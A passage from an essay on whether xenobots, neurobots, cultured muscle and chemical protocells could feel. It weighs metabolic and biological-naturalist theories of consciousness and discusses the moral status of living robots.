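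He does suggest that biopsychists can make progress by assuming that all life feels, provided that the assumption leads to models and experiments that teach biologists something new. For xenobots, biopsychists would have to predict something that a person who thinks xenobots feel nothing would not. The xenobot experiments have not produced such a prediction so far.

### A cell's voltage

Nick Lane has a specific proposal about what a simple cell might feel. Bacteria that use oxygen burn food and use the energy to pump protons out through their membrane. This leaves the inside electrically negative, typically by around 150 millivolts. The membrane is only about five nanometres thick, so the electric field across it is

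0.15 volts / (5 × 10⁻⁹ metres) = 3 × 10⁷ volts per metre

or about ten times the field at which dry air breaks down into a spark. Protons flowing back in drive the production of ATP, and in many species they also turn the rotating tails with which the bacterium swims.

Seth summarizes Lane as claiming that this voltage gives an integrated, valenced and action-oriented read-out of the cell's condition. It is integrated because low food, low oxygen and a leaky membrane can each lower the same voltage. It is valenced because its level is good or bad for the cell, which can't live long without the voltage. It is action-oriented because it powers swimming. A bacterium would thus meet the registration condition without a brain, and Lane takes the voltage to be a physical basis for feeling.

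However, the same description fits a car battery. Its voltage drops when the charge is low, the weather is cold or one of its cells has failed, and the starter motor then turns more slowly. Only the "good or bad" part does not fit, because the battery does not rebuild itself and has nothing to lose. So the valence in Lane's proposal comes from the living cell's stakes, and the voltage only reflects them. Thompson's gap remains, because this does not explain why reflecting them has to involve feeling.

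The proposal is also hard to apply to a body of many cells. In animal cells, this kind of respiration happens in the mitochondria, small compartments that descend from bacteria. A single cell can have hundreds, each with its own voltage, and these don't add up to one voltage for the whole xenobot. Lane suggests that in complex animals the mitochondria's electric fields influence how nerve cells fire, and may contribute to the brain-wide fields that doctors record from the scalp. An ordinary xenobot has mitochondria but no nerve cells for them to influence.

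A xenobot may have a voltage that belongs to its whole body. Frog skin pumps sodium inwards, which in an adult frog makes the inside of the skin positive by tens of millivolts. Xenobots have salt-pumping cells and tight seals between their surface cells, so they could have a similar voltage. A cut would lower it by letting current leak out, and in many tissues, cells near a wound crawl along the resulting electric field. An experimenter could measure the voltage across a xenobot's skin before and after a cut, then hold it constant artificially to see whether the wound still closed. If the wound stayed open, the body would have a single signal about its own damage that guided its repair. That would be a good case of registration in the weak sense, but it wouldn't show whether anything felt the cut.

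Heart muscle also responds to its own fuel supply. When ATP runs low in a heart cell, certain potassium channels open, which shortens the cell's electrical spikes and weakens its contractions. Lane's proposal therefore gives about as much reason to attribute feeling to a strip of cultured heart muscle as to a xenobot.

### Feeling in every cell

Arthur Reber, a psychologist, and František Baluška, a plant biologist, go further than Lane and hold that life and feeling always occur together. According to Thompson, their main argument is that behaviour without feeling could only be fixed and reflex-like, whereas bacteria learn, remember and adjust what they do. The first cells lived in changing surroundings, where fixed reflexes would have killed them, so Reber and Baluška conclude that these cells must have felt things from the start.

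The argument that being alive is enough for feeling is weakest where it claims that flexible behaviour needs feeling. The single-celled organism *Stentor* changes its response to repeated jolts by attaching chemical tags to its proteins, and a thermostat that learns when a family comes home also adjusts its behaviour. Ginsburg and Jablonka call the claim that stress responses involve feeling "an axiom, not an argument".

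Reber and Baluška also appeal to anaesthetics. Drugs that make people unconscious also stop plants and many single-celled organisms from responding to stimuli. If the drugs always worked by removing feeling, a microbe that stopped responding would have had feeling beforehand. But anaesthetics affect cells in many ways, and critics reply that a drug can stop a microbe from responding without removing a feeling. Likewise, if an anaesthetic abolished xenobots' response to vibration, it might only have interfered with their cilia.

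If every cell feels, it is unclear what happens when cells join together. Reber and Baluška answer that the cells in an animal keep their own feelings and also contribute to a larger one. They compare this to skills people pick up without noticing, which shape conscious thought without being part of it. Thompson is reminded of Leibniz, who wrote that a person on the shore hears the roar of the sea by hearing every wave, though no single wave stands out.

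If being alive is enough for feeling, every cell in a 3,000-cell xenobot feels, but it doesn't follow that the xenobot as a whole does. For that, something has to combine the cells' feelings. In an animal, nerves are the obvious candidate. In a xenobot, it would have to be something like the calcium signals or stress molecules that pass between neighbouring cells. Without such a link, warming a xenobot would distress thousands of cells but not the xenobot as a whole.

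In cultured skeletal muscle, cells fuse into fibres. If a hundred cells that each have a feeling of their own fuse into one fibre, either the hundred feelings merge into one or ninety-nine of them disappear. Reber and Baluška would need to say which happens, but a biologist watching the dish would see the same thing in either case.

### What a nervous system might add

Godfrey-Smith agrees with metabolic theorists that life matters to experience. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, he aims to explain subjective experience through cognitive processes in a metabolizing body. But he also thinks experience depends on how a nervous system works. In his IAI News essay, *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, he explores the idea that the make-up of a nervous system matters a great deal to felt experience and much less to intelligence.

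Godfrey-Smith (2024), in *Inferring Consciousness in Phylogenetically Distant Organisms*, writes that felt experience is characteristic of systems whose nervous systems have been shaped to produce a subject, through a combination of network interactions and large-scale dynamic patterns. Network interactions are the signals that particular nerve cells send to one another, and large-scale patterns include the slow electrical rhythms that spread over much of a brain.

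Heart muscle shows why he needs both. Its cells fire together in a wave that crosses the whole organ, producing about a millivolt at an electrode on the chest, while the brain produces only some tens of microvolts at the scalp. If large-scale electrical rhythm were enough for feeling, the heart would be an excellent candidate, and so would the ray's two fins. But a heart cell mostly passes excitation to its neighbours and doesn't compare inputs from many sources as a nerve cell does.

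Norman Cook, Antonio Damasio and a colleague have less basis for denying that muscle can feel. They propose that feeling is an inherent feature of electrically excitable cells, because the sudden reversal of a cell's voltage is a kind of internal shock that lets it sense its surroundings. Cook calls this "neuron-level sentience", but muscle cells undergo the same reversal at every twitch. Thompson adds that excitability can't be what sets animals apart, because plants and many microbes are excitable too.

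An ordinary xenobot has no nervous system and so, on Godfrey-Smith's account, no feeling. A neurobot is a harder case because its nerve cells fire, yet nobody has reported anything like a brain rhythm in one, and evolution has not shaped its network. Godfrey-Smith believes that feeling comes in degrees, so he could accept that a later neurobot with more nerve cells and coordinated activity has a faint version of it.

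In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* (2025), a commentary on Seth, Godfrey-Smith welcomes Seth's defence of biology but rejects the idea that everything an organism does serves to make its sensory input more predictable. The commentary does not argue for nervous systems. A male funnel-web spider can live safely in his den for many years, ambushing prey, but to mate he has to leave it and face all kinds of surprises. A male who always kept surprise to a minimum would never have offspring, and evolution favours those who take the risk. Corals, another counterexample, release their eggs and sperm into the sea on a certain cue. The timing matters greatly, but the coral never finds out whether it was right.

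Seth had already answered a version of this objection in his book *Being You*, where he says that living things must let some things change to keep others the same. Godfrey-Smith replies that reproduction doesn't keep anything the same; a male spider who stays in his den, for example, is in perfect balance but leaves no descendants.

A xenobot has no mate to find, so the spider's problem does not arise for it. It only keeps itself intact, so it fits the theory that Godfrey-Smith attacks unusually well. But this does little to help Seth. If organisms in general don't act in order to predict, then a cell's chemical upkeep is not an early form of the predictions that make up human experience, and being good at upkeep brings a xenobot no closer to feeling.

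### Seth's open question

Seth, who sees no direct connection yet between xenobots and consciousness, leaves open which living things are conscious, saying only that some forms of life may not need to combine many kinds of signal to survive. If that need separates conscious life from the rest, xenobots are probably not conscious, because as far as anyone knows, nothing makes them weigh a signal such as vibration against their fuel supply or an injury.

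He also mentions brain organoids, small balls of human nerve tissue grown in a dish, as a test of whether consciousness requires a body that acts in the world. Unlike xenobots, they have nerve cells and usually no body to move. Neurobots have some nerve cells and a body that moves.

*Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary on Seth's article, draws nearly the opposite lesson, arguing that very simple systems have such unexpected abilities that nobody can set convincing limits on what consciousness could be made of. But Seth distinguishes ability from experience, and an ability to swim or heal is a reason to expect more abilities. The surprising abilities of frog skin should make us less sure of our predictions about its behaviour, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it feels.

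The table applies each view to the three kinds of construct. Most entries are inferences from the general views, not judgments their authors have made.

| View | Xenobot | Neurobot | Cultured muscle strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | A basis for feeling in each cell; none known for the whole | The same, with some nerve cells that the fields could influence | A basis for feeling in each cell, and heart cells share their spikes |
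| Reber and Baluška | Every cell feels; the body does only if the feelings combine | The same, with nerves that might combine them | Every cell or fibre feels |
| Ginsburg and Jablonka | No sign of feeling, which leaves the matter open | The same, until one shows open-ended learning | No sign of feeling |
| Godfrey-Smith | Feels nothing | Probably feels nothing yet | Feels nothing, despite its rhythm |
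| Seth | Alive, so not excluded, but no known link to consciousness | Not excluded; no known integration of many signals | Not excluded; even less sign of integration |
| Thompson | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

### A dilemma for metabolic views

If being alive is enough for feeling, then an ordinary xenobot feels, and so do the yeast in bread dough and, if each cell counts as living, every cell in a strip of cultured muscle. If the xenobot is alive and has stakes but feels nothing, then feeling requires something besides life, and a critic can ask what life still contributes. Something without a metabolism might meet that other requirement too if it is, for example, a pattern of activity in a network.

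Biopsychists accept the second result, so they have to explain people under deep anaesthesia, who are alive and apparently feel nothing. They could say that such people do feel something but can't remember or report it, or that feeling continues in their cells. Neither answer is absurd, but nobody knows how to test either. Thompson also warns against drawing quick conclusions about microbes from people. A process that is unconscious in a human being, whose whole way of life is conscious, might still involve feeling in a creature that has only that process.

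Most metabolic theorists would rather accept the first result and say that life is necessary for feeling but not sufficient, just as a petrol engine needs fuel but also a spark. Showing that life alone doesn't produce feeling would not show that something without life could feel.

This answers the charge of inconsistency. But a mechanic can show that an engine needs fuel by draining the tank, leaving the spark plugs working and watching the engine stop, and nobody has done the equivalent with feeling. Anaesthesia removes the extra ingredient, whatever it is, and leaves the patient alive, while death removes both. Because we know of no case in which the ingredient remains without life, the fact that every creature known to feel is alive can't show whether feeling needs life as well as the ingredient. The theorist needs some further reason to think that it does.

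One possible reason is that the nervous system makes experience possible, and having something to lose makes some experiences good or bad. People do seem able to feel pain without it being bad. Some patients on morphine report that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them, and people with a rare condition called pain asymbolia, usually after brain damage, feel pain without minding it. But these cases don't support the idea that the badness comes from having something to lose, because the patients still have just as much to lose from an injury. The badness went away because their brains changed, while their metabolism continued as before.

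Another reason would be that only living material can produce the extra ingredient. The theorist would then have to name the ingredient and show that it depends on life. Eric Schwitzgebel complains in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026) that biological naturalists often leave unclear which property of living bodies matters and why. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth, argues that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. A metabolic theorist who denies that xenobots feel also has to address whether silicon could have the ingredient.

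### Moral status and precaution

Many philosophers hold that a being that can feel has moral status, meaning that people must take its interests into account for its own sake. So if a neurobot could suffer, it would matter how experimenters treated it. Biohybrid researchers have written little about this. In May 2023, Mestre and colleagues searched for publications on biohybrid devices, including xenobots, and found 1,648. Only 11 mentioned ethics in the title, abstract or keywords, and only five of those were relevant to the field and gave ethics more than a passing mention. Mestre and colleagues acknowledge that other papers may discuss ethics in the body of the text.

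They divide the ethical problems into three groups. Living robots might escape into the environment, harm people who have them implanted, or acquire moral status, for instance by becoming conscious. Their example of the last is a half-biological robot built for industry or companionship. A small neurobot in a dish seems a more immediate case, since it already has working nerve cells, while a companion robot with living parts does not yet exist.

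Some philosophers give moral status to every organism, whether or not it feels, because it is the centre of a life with its own direction. Soon after the first xenobots appeared, Coghlan and Leins pointed out in *Living robots* that this view may not cover them, because they are arguably life-forms but not organisms. Xenobots, they wrote, can't reproduce and lack the extensive, bodily integrated self-maintenance of an organism. The replication experiments have since weakened the first reason, but they considered the second more important, and it still stands. They also warned that biobots with nervous systems might at some point become sentient, and that nobody should dismiss this possibility just because the creatures are simple.

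Seth's warnings concern artificial intelligence, but they apply to neurobots too. A new kind of conscious being might suffer in ways we would not recognize, because we look for signs of suffering like our own. He argues that nobody should try to create artificial consciousness for its own sake, and that researchers should keep revising their estimates of how likely such consciousness is. He adds that on some views any conscious experience, even a neutral one, gives a being moral status.

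It makes more sense to direct precaution at constructs that several of these theories treat as candidates for feeling, because it can't extend to everything that any one theory counts as feeling. If Reber and Baluška are right that single cells feel, washing one's hands could harm more feeling things than an experiment on a xenobot does. Several hundred billion cells die in a human body every day, roughly as many as make up a hundred million xenobots. Among the constructs built so far, the neurobot is the clearest case for precaution.

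Existing rules do little to protect such constructs. The European Union's directive on laboratory animals protects frog larvae only once they can feed themselves. A neurobot lives on yolk and never grows a mouth, so it would never reach that stage, however much nerve tissue it contained. A better threshold would be evidence that a construct learns to avoid harm or seeks relief from it.

An experiment that warms neurobots to see whether they learn to avoid heat will hurt them if they can feel, and their learning to avoid it would be a reason to think it had hurt them. Experimenters could start with a gentler version, in which a neurobot gets cooler water when it turns a certain way, so that it uses its yolk more slowly. They would need to use heat only if the neurobots didn't learn to make those turns.

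## Whether the line between living and non-living machines can be held

Even if a xenobot feels nothing, a metabolic theorist can maintain that an ordinary robot could never feel anything. That claim draws a line between living and non-living machines. To find out what the line depends on, we can imagine gradually turning a xenobot into an ordinary robot and ask at each step what the theorist would say has been lost.

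### From a xenobot to a wholly synthetic robot

In a ball of 3,000 frog cells 0.6 millimetres across, each cell is about 33 micrometres wide if all are the same size, and roughly 1,000 of them form the outermost layer. If an engineer replaced the other 2,000 with a plastic bead and let the outer layer grow over it, the cilia would still push the ball through the water, and the skin would still close over a cut. The body would last about as long as before, because each cell carries its own yolk. Two-thirds of the living matter would be gone, yet a metabolic theorist would have little reason to object, because the remaining cells would still maintain a barrier that protects them all, using the bead as a non-living support.

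If the engineer instead spreads the same 1,000 cells over one face of a flat plastic strip, they no longer enclose anything, so a tear in one corner of the layer doesn't endanger the cells in another. The cells are as alive as they were on the bead, but they no longer maintain a body together.

The third machine has heart muscle on the strip and a silicon chip that times the contractions, much like the ray. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) offers a way to describe what this machine lacks, drawing on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who held that organisms act on predictions. Machines can do that too, as when a heating system uses a weather forecast. On this account, only a living system makes and repairs its own predictive model out of its own metabolism. The chip might contain an excellent model of the muscle, but a programmer wrote it, and if part of the memory failed, the muscle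 could not repair it.

Some engineers instead use living tissue to control the machine. Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, describe hybrots, which connect living tissue to sensors, motors and algorithms in a closed loop. In an early example, rat nerve cells in a dish steered a small wheeled robot, and the robot's sensors sent electrical pulses back to the dish. But the robot's movement didn't feed the cells, and a technician still had to change their fluid. A metabolic theorist would therefore say the same about this robot as about the ray: only the cells have something to lose, so any feeling in the hybrot would presumably be in the dish.

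Solé and colleagues doubt that we can say where such systems end. They describe even xenobots as extended networks that include the experimenters, the design software and the laboratory's robots. If so, the series would have no clear starting point. But something can influence a system without being part of it. A vet, a breeder and a milking machine all affect a cow, but she would go on rebuilding her own tissue from grass without them.

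In the last step, electric motors replace the muscle, leaving the robot wholly synthetic. A strict theorist would say that only the muscle cells had anything at stake, so replacing them changes nothing for the robot as a whole. A visitor to the laboratory would probably still call this the decisive step, since it removes the last living cell.

Gradual replacement is a harder case for the view that feeling requires metabolism. Suppose the engineer replaces the xenobot's skin cells one at a time with tiny motorized paddles. The skin still seals when one of 1,000 cells has been replaced and is gone when 999 have, but no single swap ends the body's self-maintenance. A vague boundary, like the one between bald and not bald, is normally harmless. This one is supposed to mark where feeling becomes possible, and it is hard to imagine a body for which it is neither true nor false that something hurts.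 A defender of the view could agree with Godfrey-Smith that feeling comes in degrees.

This series also differs from the thought experiment in which silicon parts take over everything a person's neurons do. A paddle does only one of a skin cell's jobs. It doesn't pump salt, seal against its neighbours or pass on their calcium signals. Seth cites a similar point about neurons from the philosopher Rosa Cao. Nitric oxide, a signalling molecule in the brain, passes straight through cell membranes, so a silicon neuron would need detectors for it at an unmanageable number of places. An engineer who kept adding the missing jobs to the paddle would end up building an artificial cell.

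### Adding muscle to a machine

The series can also be run backwards, starting with an ordinary computer-controlled robot arm. An engineer replaces one of its motors with a strip of cultured muscle. If the muscle dies, the computer reports a fault and carries on, just as it would if a motor burned out. A heart pacemaker is joined to living tissue much more closely, and the patient may die if it fails, but nobody thinks the pacemaker has anything to lose.

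The engineer could try to make the computer fail when the muscle dies. If the muscle somehow generated the computer's electricity, its death would switch the computer off, but the computer would be intact and would start again on mains power. If a program erased the computer's memory when the muscle died, the computer would really lose something. But the memory never needed the muscle to last, and if someone deleted the program, the memory would survive in a drawer for years. The computer would be breakable, like the soft robots that Man and Damasio propose, without having to renew itself.

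The controller would depend on the muscle as a brain depends on a liver only if the living tissue did some of the controller's upkeep, perhaps by growing the nerve cells that did the controlling. The engineer would then have replaced the silicon instead of giving it something to lose.

### Kleiner's dilemma

The series relies on self-production to separate the living machines from the rest. Johannes Kleiner doubts that any such property will separate them for long. He finds that most of the features Seth associates with life are already used in engineering or are being developed. Researchers use predictive processing and the free energy principle to design AI systems, some new chips work in continuous time and depend on fine timing, and Hinton proposed mortal computation with industrial uses in mind. If self-maintenance helped organisms survive, it may also make machines useful, in which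 case someone will build machines that have it.

So a biological naturalist whose theory rests on one of these features may soon have to count some artificial systems as alive, and possibly as conscious. They could avoid this by always choosing a feature that engineers haven't yet built, but then the theory would rest only on gaps in current engineering. A similar gap closed in chemistry in 1828, when Friedrich Wöhler made urea, which people knew as a product of animal bodies, without using a kidney. Someone who thought that only life could make such substances could point to another that nobody had yet synthesized, but each retreat would make the claim less interesting.

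The charge of gap-filling is unfair when made against the self-production requirement. Jonas described organisms as continually remaking themselves in 1944, when there were hardly any computers, and Maturana and Varela made the idea precise in the early 1970s. Their successors have refined the requirement, but none of them chose it because current machines failed it. The charge is fairer against someone who says machines lack electric fields one year and fine timing the next. A theorist can avoid it by saying in advance which construction would count as alive and accepting the result if someone builds it, but that means choosing the other side of the dilemma.

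Kleiner offers a way out through a definition. He starts from Hilary Putnam's 1967 account of pain, which described organisms as probabilistic automata, meaning machines that pass from state to state with fixed probabilities. Kleiner allows any mathematical description in place of the automaton. Functionalism in this broad sense is true if three things hold:

1. Every organism that can feel pain has a formal description of a certain kind.
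2. No such organism divides into parts that each have a description of that kind.
3. For each such description, some set of sensory inputs puts the organism in pain, and no other inputs do.

Biological naturalism is true if no kind of formal description meets all three requirements. In that case, if people need a formal description to build something, the way it is organized could not make it conscious.

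The second requirement comes from Putnam, who wanted to stop a swarm of bees from counting as one creature in pain. For anyone who agrees with Reber and Baluška that single cells can feel, the requirement fails if a frog and each of its cells feel pain because of the same kind of organization. Kleiner's definition could then have the odd result of making biological naturalism true for a reason unrelated to machines.

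Xenobots raise a more serious problem for the definition because their makers never had a formal description of a frog cell. The design software treated heart muscle as blocks that swell and shrink, and the living cells supplied everything it left out. So people can build things they can't fully describe. The definition sorts things by whether they have the right kind of description, regardless of whether they are alive, so it would group a frog with a chemical mixture that assembled itself in a way nobody could formalize.

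### Schwitzgebel's two versions

In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Eric Schwitzgebel asks what computers are supposed to lack and finds two answers among biological naturalists.

The first version is that conscious animals have some outwardly visible ability, or some broad feature of mind such as long-term memory, that computers can never have. To defend it, one has to show that this ability or feature is necessary for consciousness and that ordinary computers could not realistically have it. The leading scientific candidates, such as sharing information widely within a system or monitoring one's own states, look like things a computer could do. Schwitzgebel suggests taking the simplest animal one believes to be conscious, perhaps a frog. The biological naturalist must then hold that no ordinary computer could ever match a frog. Robots can't do so yet, but Schwitzgebel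 thinks they are getting closer.

On the second version, a computer-controlled robot might one day match the frog in all these respects but would still feel nothing, because it is made of the wrong material. Schwitzgebel has two objections. In one, developed with Jeremy Pober, he argues that intelligent life has plausibly evolved elsewhere in the observable universe, made of many different materials. It would be suspiciously flattering to suppose that we are conscious and that most of these equally sophisticated beings are not. If some other materials can support consciousness, anyone who says that silicon chips are too different has to explain why.

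Schwitzgebel's other objection is that the second version disconnects consciousness from psychology. If two beings learned, planned, talked and cooperated equally well, but only one of them was conscious, consciousness would make no difference to any of the abilities we associate with it. Schwitzgebel admits this is possible but thinks it needs an argument. He doesn't claim to have refuted either version.

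The argument from aliens is weaker against a metabolic view than against a view that requires carbon. Whatever evolved aliens are made of, they have presumably had to feed, grow and repair themselves. If all of them are conscious, then consciousness can occur in many kinds of metabolism, but it doesn't follow that a computer that never makes any of its own parts could be conscious. The metabolic theorist can also say why some differences in material matter and others don't, depending on whether they affect the material's role in a body that keeps itself going.

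The objection from psychology is harder to answer. A frog builds new skin from the flies it eats, which no robot can do. But growing skin isn't the kind of ability that makes us think a frog is conscious, and a robot that hunted flies without digesting them would seem just as alert. Xenobots are made of frog cells but have almost none of a frog's abilities, and few people find them better candidates for feeling than a robot that had all those abilities but no frog cells. That reaction may be mistaken, but it suggests that people looking for feeling pay more attention to behaviour than to metabolism.

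### Levin and the steam engine

In his commentary *Diverse Intelligence*, Michael Levin doubts that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness could be made of. He points to the unexpected abilities of simple systems, bodies that act in unfamiliar kinds of space, and hybrids of evolved and engineered material. Seth ends his article by warning that confusing minds with language models makes us overestimate machines and underestimate ourselves. Levin replies that drawing limits risks underestimating both.

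The hybrids bear most directly on the replacement series. A metabolic theorist doesn't need a rule that a body must be, say, half living. Such a rule would be arbitrary, since engineers can mix living and synthetic material in almost any proportion. But self-maintenance need not vary continuously with the mixture. The bead with a skin is mostly plastic and keeps itself going, while a strip completely covered with muscle does not.

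Levin's conclusion is also about what we can know. Doctors often can't say exactly when a patient lost consciousness under an anaesthetic, even though the patient did lose it. Similarly, our failure to find a limit wouldn't show that every material can support feeling. *Cognition spaces*, which Levin co-wrote, doesn't settle the matter either. It places simple systems, including bacteria, organoids and xenobots, on a map whose three axes are spatial, computational and developmental complexity. None of the axes records whether a system produces itself, so the map could not show a metabolic line even if there were one.

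Another commentary, *Steam-engine naturalism*, objects both to Seth's claim that only some biological systems are conscious and to his case against artificial consciousness. Seth bases that case on predictive processing, the free energy principle and active inference, the idea that organisms act to make their predictions come true. Godfrey-Smith also thinks Seth is mistaken here.

The free energy principle alone does little to distinguish living things from steam engines. Many old engines had a governor, a pair of spinning balls that swung outwards as the engine sped up and partly closed the steam valve. Such an engine runs at close to one speed nearly all the time, so its speed is rarely surprising, and under the principle a lasting system must keep surprise low. The engine also turns concentrated fuel into waste heat, as Seth says organisms do. Unlike an organism, though, it doesn't build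 or mend its own parts. To classify the engine as non-living, Seth has to rely on self-production, and free energy adds little to that argument.

In *Is biology necessary for consciousness?*, Reichert asks why it should matter for consciousness that animals consist of cells that regenerate. On his reading, Seth's argument begins with the brain's predictions, extends them to all life through the free energy principle, and then has to single out some living things as special to avoid the conclusion that bacteria are conscious. Reichert suggests that it might be better to go back to the brain's model of the world, which a computer could perhaps have too. He also notes that Seth's opponents don't need computational functionalism, because the material might matter and both carbon and silicon might be suitable.

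### A demanding kind of functionalism

Seth's reply to the commentators is titled *The Stuff Matters*, but in the original article he allows that a living system not made of carbon might have the same close connection between its material and its activity at many scales. He adds that this raises the question of what counts as living, which he leaves for another time.

Seth makes a second concession, about what "depending on the material" means. Consciousness might depend on what living matter is in itself, or on functions defined partly by a material, as digestion is defined by breaking down real food. Seth doesn't choose between these readings, because a property that looks basic at one level may turn out to be a pattern of activity at a finer one. The excitability of a heart cell, for example, looks like a basic property of living tissue, but it is explained by channels that let ions through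 the cell's membrane. If finer-grained functions explain metabolism and self-production in the same way, Seth is content, because "Life would still matter".

This turns his view into a kind of functionalism, at least on the second reading. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) classifies biological naturalism as "organismic" functionalism on similar grounds, since a different physical system might in principle have the same causal powers. Christian de Weerd, in a report for Rethink Priorities, asks whether the difference from computational functionalism is then sharp or a matter of degree. He also notes that some biological naturalists claim only that certain biological properties are necessary for consciousness, and he adds that a system might have those properties without being alive.

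The difference remains sharp in one respect, because self-production requires matter to pass through a body and become part of it, and a simulated cell makes no molecules. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) reaches much the same position from the idealist view that consciousness is the basis of reality. It holds that autopoiesis does not in principle depend on particular materials, but does require actual self-production from raw matter.

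Depending on a particular material is a much weaker requirement than producing that material. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure chips for various tasks. Seth recounts that some of the winning designs relied on where their components lay in relation to the chip's power supply, and that others worked only at certain room temperatures, so Thompson tried evolving them in fridges. Such a design could not be relied on to work when copied to another chip. The chips were therefore closely tied to their material, although they produced none of it.

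*Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) suggests loosening the metabolic requirement. If we can describe the relevant features of life in terms of information, the question is whether an artificial system can be an individual in that informational sense, whatever it is made of. A metabolic theorist should resist replacing metabolism with an informational description, because neither a description of self-production nor a simulated cell produces anything.

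The line can be held if it separates systems that produce themselves from systems that don't. It then no longer separates natural systems from artificial ones, or carbon-based systems from others. The theorist gains a clear criterion but gives up any general objection to the idea that machines could feel. Reichert's question remains unanswered, because a precise account of self-production doesn't explain why feeling should depend on it.

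### Building from non-living matter

The opposite test is whether lifeless chemicals can cross the line. Chemists call the results protocells, small compartments with some of the abilities of a cell. In 2001 Pier Luigi Luisi's group in Zurich worked with tiny hollow spheres whose walls were made of oleic acid, the main fatty acid in olive oil. The group added a related oil that turns into oleic acid on contact with water, and does so faster when spheres are already present. They also added a chemical that destroys oleic acid, so the wall material, like the enzyme in the earlier equation, was forming and breaking down at the same time. When production was faster than destruction, the number of spheres grew. When the two were equal, the number stayed constant while the material was continually replaced, and when destruction was faster, the spheres disappeared.

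These spheres meet the conditions of the metabolic view surprisingly well. Matter passes through them, they decay unless production continues, the wall helps to make more wall, and each sphere has its own boundary. The muscle-driven ray as a whole does worse on most of these points, although it swims and the spheres do nothing that anyone would call behaviour. But the spheres cannot respond if destruction speeds up, because the balance between production and destruction depends on what the chemists add. Most metabolic theorists would say that the spheres lack regulation, and most would also want more than a single loop of production.

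In 2025 Neal Devaraj's group at the University of California, San Diego, described artificial membranes that break down without a chemical fuel. The fuel drives reactions that join simpler molecules into membrane lipids. In the same year Juan Pérez-Mercader's group at Harvard reported spheres that formed under green light from a few simple molecules that living things don't use. The spheres grew, then burst or shed material that formed new spheres. Other groups use a mixture of enzymes and ribosomes purified from bacteria. The mixture makes proteins from DNA in a test tube and has replaced several of its own enzymes, though not all its parts. It is closer to a working cell than the membranes or spheres are, but it begins with parts that living cells made.

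Dusty plasma is a stranger candidate. It is an electrically charged gas containing fine solid grains that can float and arrange themselves into regular patterns. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) proposes using a chamber of it to find out which physical conditions life-like organization needs, arguing that we should ask whether a material can sustain such organization before asking whether it is intelligent. The gas partly sustains itself, since free electrons knock more electrons out of its atoms. But the grains come from outside, and when someone turns off the power, they fall to the floor of the chamber unchanged. It is hard to see why a dusty plasma would have stakes if a candle flame doesn't.

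Damiano, Fleres and colleagues (2026), in *Wetware network-based AI*, want to use such chemistry to build agents, which they compare with electromechanical robots and xenobots. Xenobots develop in ways inherited from the frog's evolution, whereas a chemical agent's organization would come from reactions that support one another. The researchers hope that networks of such reactions could control soft robots, and they suggest that minimal cognition might not require life. The article lays out a research programme and roadmap, and it concerns cognition rather than feeling.

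If the plan succeeded, the protocell would meet all the conditions and have a metabolism, so it would not be a counterexample to the metabolic view. It would, however, remove the doubt, present with every xenobot, that its stakes come from the frog. A first sign of success might be a protocell that moved towards fuel when it began to run short of membrane. It would be regulating its own survival in a way that no xenobot is known to do, and it would have no animal ancestors.
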